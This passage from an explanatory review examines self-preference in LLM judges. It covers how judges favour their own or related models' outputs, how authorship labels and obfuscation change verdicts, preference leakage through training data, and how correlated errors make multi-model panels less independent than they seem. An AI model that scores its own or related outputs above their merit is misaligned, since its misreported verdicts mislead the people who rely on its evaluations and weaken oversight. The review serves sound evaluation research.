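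A crossed design can separate such tastes from favouritism, as it did for model families. Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between descriptions of products, papers and films, one written by a person and the other by one of the same five models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices, adjusting for how much all five models liked each model's text and for each judge's general preference for model-written text. The estimated extra support for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% range of −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points.

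All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones far more often than people did. Each model chose them between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. If a researcher had tested only GPT-4 and compared it with people, the gap would have looked like strong self-preference. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result concerns short promotional and descriptive texts.

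### Changing the stated author

Another approach keeps the text fixed and changes only the author named in the prompt. Chae and colleagues did this with their sets of story ingredients. For each judge, they paired 40 of its own sets with sets by another model that it had scored nearly the same without labels. The judge then scored each set three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with a label naming "another language model".

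The 0.4-point gap between the two labels, described earlier, arose differently from judge to judge. Compared with their scores for unlabeled sets, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled "own" and lower scores to sets labeled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" sets, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" sets. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered scores for "other" sets more.

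Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a common style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The label therefore doesn't raise every score.

These experiments isolate a judge's reaction to a statement about authorship. They can't explain self-preference in blind tests, where the prompt contains no such statement. They matter more for self-refinement, where a model reviews and revises text identified as its own.

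Real names may have a different effect from anonymous labels. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing which model had written each medical answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. A name also carries a reputation, which may affect scores. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, so Claude appeared to favor itself and Gemini appeared to underrate itself.

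Knowing who wrote an answer may also matter less when the judge is checking a fact than when it is rating a story. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had models judge their own answers immediately after writing them. The models accepted answers about as often as when they judged as outsiders. In both cases, seeing the chain of reasoning behind an answer changed the judge's verdicts and could mislead it.

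### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, instead tried to hide authorship. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, and each answer came with a short explanation. In cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, they had a separate model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

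This small change made the judges more accurate. Mistral-Small-24B picked the right answer in 26.8% of these cases before the change and 33.5% after it, and Kimi K2 rose from 28.8% to 32.2%. Worse wording could have caused these gains, so Mahbub and Feng ran two checks. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and 30 human annotators found no difference in quality across 500 examples.

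The edits seem to affect a judge most when the text is its own, but it's less clear that they work by preventing recognition. Mistral's accuracy at identifying its own answers fell only from 8.3% to 7.1%. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so Mistral nearly always attributed its own answer to the other model even before the edits. Judges' preference for predictable text could also explain the effect, since swapping in a synonym makes a judge's own wording less predictable.

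Pombal and colleagues found evidence that predictability doesn't fully explain favouritism. Among the programs that judges found easiest to predict, judges still wrongly passed their own failing programs 1.48 times as often as other models'. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge identified as its own. But a judge may have claimed a program because it rated the program highly, so this doesn't show that recognition came before the favourable judgment.

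In their next experiment, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its opponent's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, although it should have fallen further if style were the only cause. They concluded that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was its own wrong one.

Exchanging the explanations then separated style from belief. Each judge saw its opponent's correct option with an explanation the judge had written, and its own wrong option with an explanation the opponent had written. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, so an explanation in their own style could outweigh their original choice. The two weaker judges became less accurate.

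Together, these experiments suggest that both familiar wording and agreement with the content contribute to self-preference. Only the preference for familiar wording is clearly a bias about authorship. A judge that accepts its own mistake would also accept the same mistake in another model's answer, and hiding the author can't prevent that.

Disguising answers can also turn a judge's vote away from its own answer when that answer is right. Across all items with one right answer, six of nine judges became more accurate when answers were disguised, but accuracy fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had shown strong harmful self-preference.

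### Does reasoning reduce favoritism?

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with matched controls and reported limited, inconsistent benefits. The results in their tables are somewhat more favorable to reasoning. Each cell below gives the excess over the control, in points, first for verdicts without reasoning and then for verdicts with it.

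| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The excess fell in 11 of the 15 cases, including all five on MMLU. The text describes a rise on MMLU, but this fits the figures before the control, when four of the five judges voted for their own wrong answers more often. On mathematics, though, three of the five judges showed more favoritism with reasoning, and the increase for Qwen2.5-14B was large.

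The results with and without reasoning cover different numbers of items, so some of the changes may come from the choice of items. For Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500, there were 28 items without reasoning and 122 with it.

Reasoning may also lower the harmful self-preference rate just by making a judge more reliable in general. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with its reasoning mode on and off. Its verdicts were more consistent with reasoning on for every bias tested. On the test of wordy answers, consistency rose from 73.9% to 83.5%.

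Comparisons between different models don't establish whether reasoning affects self-preference. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had a self-preference of 12.4 points and the ordinary version 9.0, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, also reasoning models, favored other models' answers by about 10 points. But DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking changed most of their verdicts when the answers were swapped, so their scores come from the small share of choices that stayed consistent. A cleaner test would give one judge the same answers and the same controls, with and without reasoning.

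## When the judged models or their relatives supply the reference

Matched controls and DBG scores both compare a judge with a reference, so both are inaccurate if the judge's own preferences have influenced that reference. This circularity is most direct when the judge votes on the panel that supplies the reference, and hardest to see when a panel member was trained on the judge's text. The error usually hides the judge's bias but sometimes exaggerates it, and in simpler cases its size can be calculated with arithmetic.

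### A judge on its own panel

Suppose a judge gives its own answers a win rate of 59%, and two outside models each give them 50%. Compared with the outside models, the judge's excess is 9 points. If the judge joins them on a panel of three that averages its members' figures, the panel's win rate rises to 53% and the excess falls to 6. In general, for a panel of K members,

judge − panel = (1 − 1/K) × (judge − average of the other members).

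The measured bias therefore shrinks by a fraction 1/K. A researcher can undo this by multiplying the result by K/(K − 1), or avoid it by leaving out the judge's own vote.

Majority voting makes the error harder to predict. On a panel of three, the judge decides the outcome only when the other two members disagree. Any two members of the panel used by Chen and colleagues agreed on 81 to 87% of items, so a third would decide the other 13 to 19%. If all of the judge's 9 extra points came from those items, the panel would follow it every time and the measured bias would be zero. If they all came from items where the other two agreed, the measured bias would be the full 9 points. A small bias mostly changes votes on close items, where other models also tend to split, so a majority vote may well hide more than a third of it.

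*M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, uses such a panel. It averages scores from GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and also ranks all three. To measure self-preference, *M-GATE* compares each judge's score with the mean of the other two, so that the judge's own score doesn't shrink the measured difference. Judges scored their own model's responses 0.035 higher than the other two judges did (95% range 0.014 to 0.056), and most of the effect came from the Google judge. Since each judge supplies a third of the final score, the average gain for a judge's own model is only about 0.012. Averaging a judge's vote with the others makes a leaderboard fairer, but using that average as the reference makes a test of the judge less sensitive.

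### Judges as one another's reference

If every judge grades every answer, each judge can be compared with all the others. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* did this with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. The models answered 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then saw all eight answers to every question, in random order and without model names, and ranked them. The main measure is the average rank the seven other judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

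On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked those same answers (95% range 1.18 to 1.26). The effect appeared in all eight judges and ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The pooled effect was 1.26 positions without the scoring criteria, and between 0.53 and 0.62 in 200 simulated consultations.

These figures slightly overstate the bias, because a judge can't move its own answer up a ranking without moving others down. Suppose an answer deserves rank r and every judge promotes its own answer by s positions. Each judge then pushes its seven rivals down by a total of s positions, or s/7 each on average. The author ranks its answer at r − s, and the other judges rank it at r + s/7. The measured gap is

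(r + s/7) − (r − s) = (8/7)s.

The gap of 1.22 therefore corresponds to an average self-promotion of about 1.07 positions.

The published win rates confirm this. On average, the judges ranked their own answers above 65.2% of competitors, for an average position of 3.43. Every set of eight contains one answer from each judge, so without self-preference the judges' own answers would average position 4.5, regardless of the models' quality. The difference is 1.07 positions. For J judges the factor is J/(J − 1), which also gives the 4/3 in the four-family study by Awuni and colleagues.

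The correction works for the average but not for a single judge, because a judge that promotes its own answer lowers the rank of only the answers it moves ahead of. For example, Claude Opus 5's answers ranked best overall, and it placed them above 99.4% of competitors. It gave them an average rank of 1.04, while the other judges gave them 2.01, so its measured bias is 0.97. But GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers an average rank of 1.44, which is possible only if it put itself first, ahead of Opus, on at least 56% of questions. If Opus's answers were in fact the best nearly every time, a fair judge in its place would have had the same measured bias.

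Relatives cause an error in the opposite direction. The seven "outside" judges for each answer include the other model from the author's family. When the researchers compared both of a family's judges with the six unrelated ones, the gap was 1.27 positions. They wrote that this can't show whether the sibling model has a preference of its own, because the family average includes the author. But the two pooled gaps together allow an estimate, if every answer counts equally:

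| Who ranked the answer | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Its author | 3.43 |
| The other model in the author's family | 3.66 |
| The six unrelated judges | 4.82 |

Self-preference would have measured 0.23 positions against a reference made up only of siblings, compared with 1.39 against a reference of unrelated judges. Removing the judge from the panel therefore achieves little if its sibling stays. These figures are averages over four families, so one or two families could account for most of the siblings' preference.

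Peer rankings also can't establish who is right, and a review by physicians was still incomplete when the researchers published.

Another problem with peer scores is that some judges are stricter than others. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), Google's small model gemma3:4b gave its own outputs an average score of 0.849, while the other judges gave them 0.955. Much of this gap probably reflects strictness toward all models rather than a bias against its own outputs. No judge in the study scored its own outputs more than 0.045 below the average it gave other models, so gemma3:4b can't have given the others an average above 0.894.

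### Matching answers by model scores

A test for self-preference can also become circular when researchers use model scores to find answers of equal quality. Suppose a judge overrates its own answers by b. If it gives the same score to one of its own answers and a rival's, its own is actually worse by b. When asked to choose between the two, the judge would pick its own half the time, so the test would find no self-preference, however large b was.

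Yang and colleagues avoided this by using scores from two models outside the test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But any bias in those scores still affects the result. In the notation used for the DBG score, if the scorers overrate the judge's answers by b̄, a judge with bias b_A picks its own answer from a pair they scored as equal with probability σ(b_A − b̄). As with the DBG score, the result depends only on the difference between the two biases, so it can't be used to measure either one separately.

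The researchers meant to exclude the scorers' families from the test, but they included Gemma 3 12B and 27B, which are made by Google, as is Gemini, one of the scorers. The two Gemma models had self-preference scores of 18.1 and 15.2 points. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the Gemma answers in the "equal" pairs were the weaker ones, and the models' true self-preference is larger than these scores.

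Yang and colleagues also say that stronger models often show more self-preference, but their data support a weaker claim. They found no clear linear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. They tested how often each model picked the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points out of ten. Across the 20 models, the correlation between success on this test and self-preference is only about 0.17. Of the 13 models that were right at least 80% of the time, six favored themselves by more than 8 points, four favored others by more than 8 points, and three were in between. A judge that is good at recognizing the better answer can evidently still be biased, either toward itself or toward others.

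Noise in the scores could produce a false link between strength and self-preference, just as a noisy reference does in a regression. When a strong and a weak model's answers get the same score, the strong model's answer is still better by (1 − ρ)Δ on average, where ρ is the scores' reliability and Δ is the true gap between the models. A strong model that judges fairly will therefore tend to choose its own answer. The two scorers' rankings had a correlation of 0.66, which implies that their average has a reliability of roughly 0.79. If the true gap were one point, answers with equal scores would differ in quality by about 0.2 points on average, nearly as much as the 0.25 that the researchers treated as negligible.

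Three experts checked the matching by sorting 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. The scores agreed with their groupings on 79.8% of pairs, in a sample chosen to be difficult. That rate is respectable, but we can't tell from it whether the disagreements favored particular models, which is what matters for measuring bias.

### Training judges to agree

Some researchers use the judges' consensus to correct the judges. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge one another's answers, producing 450,000 pairwise judgments. They converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise more after a win against a stronger opponent. They then trained a small neural network to adjust how much each verdict counts, using the average of all ten judges' ratings as the target and no human labels.

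On 100 new prompts, the typical spread between judges' ratings of the same model fell from 194 Elo points to 71, and the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges, which served as the training target, had a correlation of 0.89, so anyone able to run all ten would have done better to average them. The method is more useful for improving a single judge once the network has been trained. All of these correlations are uncertain because there were only ten models to rate.

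One experiment shows why agreement is a risky goal. The network normally receives information about how similar each answer is to the one the judge would have written. When Zhang and colleagues removed that information, the spread fell even further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, well below its starting value. The researchers call this combination of more agreement and less accuracy a "false consensus".

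Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that, under simplified assumptions, moving judges toward their average can't increase their total error. Suppose three judges misrate a model by +60, −30 and 0 points. Their average error is +10, so moving all three to the average cuts the total error from 90 points to 30. If the errors are +60, +30 and 0, the average is +30, so the total stays at 90 and the judge who was accurate is now wrong by 30 points. Consensus helps when judges err in different directions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, training toward the consensus may reinforce it.

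### When a judge writes its own answer key

A model can also influence the reference by writing the solutions that judges grade against, as GPT-4 did for MT-bench. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (*No Free Labels*, 2025) reviewed GPT-4's solutions to 40 maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

The researchers corrected these solutions and added 160 business and finance questions with answers written by financial professionals. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as right or wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the responses under several conditions, including having no reference answer, having their own answer as the reference, and having an expert's answer as the reference.

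Agreement with experts depended on whether the judge could solve the problem itself. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its choices between a right and a wrong response agreed well with the experts' verdicts, with a kappa of 0.78 without a reference, 0.86 with its own answer as the reference and 0.92 with an expert's. On questions a judge had answered incorrectly, agreement was much lower unless an expert supplied the reference.

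| Kappa on questions the judge got wrong | No reference | Judge's own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

None of the five judges did better with its own answer than with no reference, though most of the drops are within the margins of error. When the judges marked single responses, two of them did somewhat better with their own answer. The judges did much better, and consistently so, with an expert's answer than with any other reference or none. Even the small Qwen model judged better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did with no reference.

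A judge's own answer therefore helps mainly on questions the judge could already grade fairly well without it, and a researcher without an answer key can't tell which questions those are. Using that answer as the reference also makes self-preference worse. If the reference contains a mistake, responses with the same mistake look correct, and the judge's own responses are the most likely to share it. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own incorrect responses more often than other models' incorrect responses, and that the gap was especially large when the judges used their own reference or none.

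An expert's reference answer seems to be useful mostly because it is correct. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa for all five judges was 0.69 with an expert's reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o reference that people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. People can therefore check a model's reference answers instead of writing their own, which takes less work.

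The same problem can affect a panel whose members have no connection with the judge. If they grade against a solution the judge wrote, they will tend to repeat its mistakes, and the judge's support for its own wrong answers will look justified.

### Links through training data

The least visible route is through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favors a "student" model trained on the judge's writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. To limit influence from other models, they started from versions that had not yet been trained as assistants. They then compared the students in pairs, using the three models that had written the answers as judges.

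Their preference leakage score is based on how far, in percent, the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. For example, if each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If the students were equally good and the judges equally biased, each judge gave its own student about 62%, or 12 points too much. The score was 27.9% for the Qwen students of the same teachers, and 16.4% and 21.9% for students of Llama and Gemini. But it was only −0.1% and 1.7% for students of GPT-4o and Llama. Those two judges may not favor their own students, or their preferences may be so similar that their biases cancel in the comparison.

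Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Source of the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's output, using different prompts | 22.3% |
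| A close relative of the judge (same series) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative (same family, different series) | 2.8% |

A second generation of training barely weakened the effect. A model can therefore pick up a judge's habits from text the judge never wrote. The training method mattered more. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers the student had written, the score fell to 5.2%.

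These students learned from a single teacher, while developers usually mix many sources. When Li and colleagues replaced part of the training data with human writing or text from other models, leakage decreased as the teacher's share did, but they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

This makes full independence hard to establish. Most developers don't disclose their training data, and some may not know which models wrote the web text they collected. Asking the judges doesn't help either. When the three teachers tried to identify their own students' writing, their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, no better than guessing. A small trained classifier told the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time, so the students' writing does contain detectable traces of their teachers. But training such a classifier requires samples from every suspected source, and researchers can't choose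 those samples without knowing what the sources might be.

A panel member that learned from the same text as the judge will tend to overrate the judge's answers and hide the judge's bias, while one related to the opponent will exaggerate that bias. A member that overrates one side by 12 points shifts the average of a three-member panel by 4 points, which is about as large as the DBG scores of the larger models in the study by Chen and colleagues. A typical commercial model learns from many sources, so it would presumably cause a smaller shift.

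Researchers who train their own models can at least check the links they know about. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI coach for dental hygiene, records separately whether each judge is related to the model behind the coach and to the source of the training data. It uses Gemma 4 31B, which is related to neither, as a neutral control.

A judge can also influence a system without supplying its training text. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, from the University of New Hampshire, discusses search systems that use a judge model to sort their results before the same model grades them. The sorting improves the results even when people do the grading. But once the whole field adopts the technique and systems adapt to the judge that ranks them, a high score may partly reflect how closely a system follows that judge.

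### When peer references are good enough

The case for peer references is partly practical. Yang and colleagues used model scores that cost $77.81 and estimated that human ratings of the same 2,000 answers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Peers can also grade answers to questions that have no answer key, and new models can be added as they appear, both to write answers and to judge them.

Peer references also have an advantage in principle because they give no judge a special position. An outside panel lets a few models decide what counts as quality, and the result depends on which models the researcher picked. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* develops this idea by estimating model quality and judge reliability together, from pairwise comparisons alone. It reports better agreement with human preferences than methods that weight all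 judges equally. However, its reliability parameter describes how sharply a judge distinguishes strong models from weak ones, and a judge can do that well while still favoring itself.

Peer references work best for measuring average self-preference in a balanced design. If every judge ranks one answer from every judge, differences in quality cancel exactly, as they did in the medical study, so the researcher doesn't need to know which answers were best. The reference for each answer should leave out its author and the author's known relatives. The researcher should also correct for the fact that moving one answer up a ranking moves others down. The excluded-family reference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used is a compromise between a peer reference and an outside panel.

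Using the same votes as a standard of quality also requires that the judges' biases point in different directions and that no family has enough votes for its preferences to dominate. Awuni and colleagues warn that someone who knows which judges favor which family could pick a panel that makes a chosen family win. Software can flag judges that disagree with the rest, as *LLM-FACETS* (2026) does to find "rogue judges", but a flagged judge may be the only one without the common bias. No choice of peers rules out shared mistakes, because even unrelated models can make them.

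*The Judge Is Not Impartial* recommends using judges from several families and reporting each judge's results separately. Readers who learn of a new link between two models can then remove the affected votes and recalculate the ranking.

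## Shared errors and limited ability in uninvolved panels

Keeping the models that wrote the answers, and models related to them, off the panel removes one source of bias. The remaining models can still make mistakes, including the same ones as each other, and misjudge answers beyond their ability. Even mistakes that favor neither side can distort a test for self-preference.

### Random errors pull win rates toward 50%

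Suppose model A's answers are better than model B's on 70 of 100 items, and the panel picks the better answer 80% of the time, whoever wrote it. The panel correctly credits A with 56 of its 70 wins and wrongly credits it with 6 of its 30 losses, so it reports a win rate of 62%. If A judges the same pairs without error, it reports 70%, which gives it a DBG score of 8 points even though it has no bias.

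The error reverses for a weak author, whose win rate the panel overstates. If A truly wins 30% of the time, the same panel's labels put its win rate at 38%. If A overrates itself by 8 points as a judge, its own labels also give 38%, so its score is zero and the bias goes undetected.

Call A's true win rate w and the panel's error rate e_P. The panel reports w + e_P(1 − 2w). If the judge also makes random mistakes, at a rate e_J, its own figure shifts in the same way, and the difference is

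DBG = (e_J − e_P)(1 − 2w).

An unbiased judge's score is zero if the judge and the panel are equally accurate, or if the two models are evenly matched. Otherwise, an unbiased judge seems to favor itself if it makes more mistakes than the panel and usually loses, like the smallest Qwen models, or if it makes fewer mistakes than the panel and usually wins.

A panel's mistakes may also fall mostly on one side. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a general formula for the resulting error:

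reported win rate − true win rate = (1 − q)(1 − w) − (1 − p)w.

Here p is the share of A's real wins that the panel recognizes, and q is the share of A's real losses that it recognizes. With p and q both at 0.8 and w at 0.7, the result is −8 points, as in the first example. But a panel that is right on 80% of items could also make all its mistakes in A's favor or all of them against A, so A's measured win rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Dorner and colleagues conclude that high agreement with the truth puts only a loose limit on the bias.

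Panels may be less than 80% accurate. The panel in the DBG experiments agreed with people on 74% of items. In the four-family study by Awuni and colleagues, the panel matched the human verdict on 57.1% of the 266 pairs on which two annotators agreed. Ties were allowed in that study, and always giving the most common verdict would have scored 42.1%. Some of these disagreements are surely human mistakes. Researchers can correct for a panel's error rates if they know them. Otherwise, they may hope to reduce the errors by adding judges.

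### Counting effective votes

That hope rests on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Three independent judges who are each right 75% of the time are all right on 42% of items, and exactly two are right on another 42%, so the majority is right on 84%. With nine such judges, the majority is right on 95%. In the example with a true win rate of 70%, the false bias is 10 points with one of these judges, 6 with three and 2 with nine.

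A panel of three identical judges does no better than one of them. The judges are always right or wrong together, so their majority is still right 75% of the time and the false bias stays at 10 points.

Real judges' errors fall somewhere between independent and identical, and the correlation of those errors measures where. A researcher calculates it by marking each judge's verdicts as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlating the two lists. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, they are both wrong on 9% of items when their errors are independent, on 18% when the correlation is 0.44, and on 30% when their errors are identical.

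Correlation makes the average of several votes noisier. With K judges and an average correlation of φ, the variance of the average is (1 + (K − 1)φ)/K times the variance of a single vote. With n independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = K / (1 + (K − 1)φ).

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, n is 9/4.52, or 2.0. As K grows, n approaches 1/φ, so at this correlation a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.3 independent ones. n describes how noisy the averaged vote is and doesn't translate directly into an accuracy.

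### Nine judges that counted as two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of four tasks. Two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story better. In these three tasks, 100 people labeled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. The fourth task, RewardBench, asks which of two responses is better and has fixed labels, so it is the closest to a reference panel's work.

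| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The fourth column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently. The actual majority vote scored 7 to 22 points lower than the simulated one. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, though a researcher needs the correct labels to identify the best judge.

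Unanimous verdicts were wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. The expected rate for independent judges was about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between them, which averaged 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting judges by accuracy, or using a standard method for estimating each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap to independence.

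Some of the measured correlation may come from the labels. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. Suppose nine judges err independently on 5% of two-option items, and the labels are wrong on 2%. The measured correlation would be 0.25, and the nine independent judges would look like three. On sentence pairs that people themselves dispute, the judges may also share a defensible reading that most annotators rejected. Kohli checked the MNLI items on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the panel still counted as only 2.67 votes. Bad labels can therefore explain part of the result but probably not most of it.

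### How far the figure of two carries over

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the panel provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the calculation ignored shared errors. Ignoring shared errors can therefore also make the standard errors of panel-based win rates too small.

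The count also depends on what the votes are used for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models items from the same three language tasks. The panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes when measured by right and wrong answers, and 2.3 to 3.8 people drawn at random when measured by how closely the spread of its votes matched the spread of human labels.

They also found that the most accurate judges don't make the best panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two with less accurate models that made different mistakes. In all eight cases they tested, at least one such swap made the panel more diverse and raised the accuracy of its majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The gains are small, and the panels might do less well on new items because the researchers chose the swaps using human labels for the same items on which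 they measured accuracy.

The type of question affects a panel's reliability more than the choice of members. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models answer questions rather than judge answers. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The models' wrong answers varied on the mathematics problems, while on the science questions they tended to share the same misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

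When a panel chooses the better of two answers, only one verdict can be wrong, so any two members that are wrong agree with each other. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement on a number, where mistaken members can give different answers. Panels may still be more reliable in mathematics, because their members can work out the solution.

### The earlier case for juries

These findings seem to conflict with *Replacing Judges with Juries*, which found in 2024 that a panel of three small models judged better than GPT-4. The three were Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the judges decided whether an answer contained the information in a human-written reference answer. The table gives their agreement with human annotators as kappa.

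| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4, but it beat its own best member by at most 0.014 and lost to it once. Most of its advantage over GPT-4 came from using judges that suited the task. GPT-4 tended to bring in outside knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference, and an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

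Kohli also sees no contradiction, because a panel can beat a typical judge without beating the best one. For someone who can't tell in advance which judge is best, a panel still avoids the risk of relying on a bad one and dilutes each member's quirks. In the 2024 study, the differences between the panel's scores and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

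Later work undermines the stronger inference that models from different companies give nearly independent judgments. The 2024 judges also had a reference answer, so their judgments rarely depended on their own knowledge of the facts. An uninvolved panel that supplies the reference has no such answer to work from, so gaps in its members' knowledge become errors in the labels.

### Models that make the same mistakes

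The largest survey of shared mistakes is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both answered wrongly. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on the second, where it would give 13%.

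Common ownership explained some of the shared errors. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 points more often than other pairs. But two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company or a base architecture mattered somewhat more than accuracy. Researchers want accurate models on a panel, but these models are also the most likely to share their remaining mistakes.

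These figures overstate the problem for two reasons. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, so models can be expected to agree on them more often than if they chose at random. Errors in the answer key also cause correct models to be marked wrong for giving the same answer, which affects accurate models most and could produce some of the link between accuracy and agreement.

Shared mistakes affect the verdicts that judges give. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that err as they do. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, has three steps:

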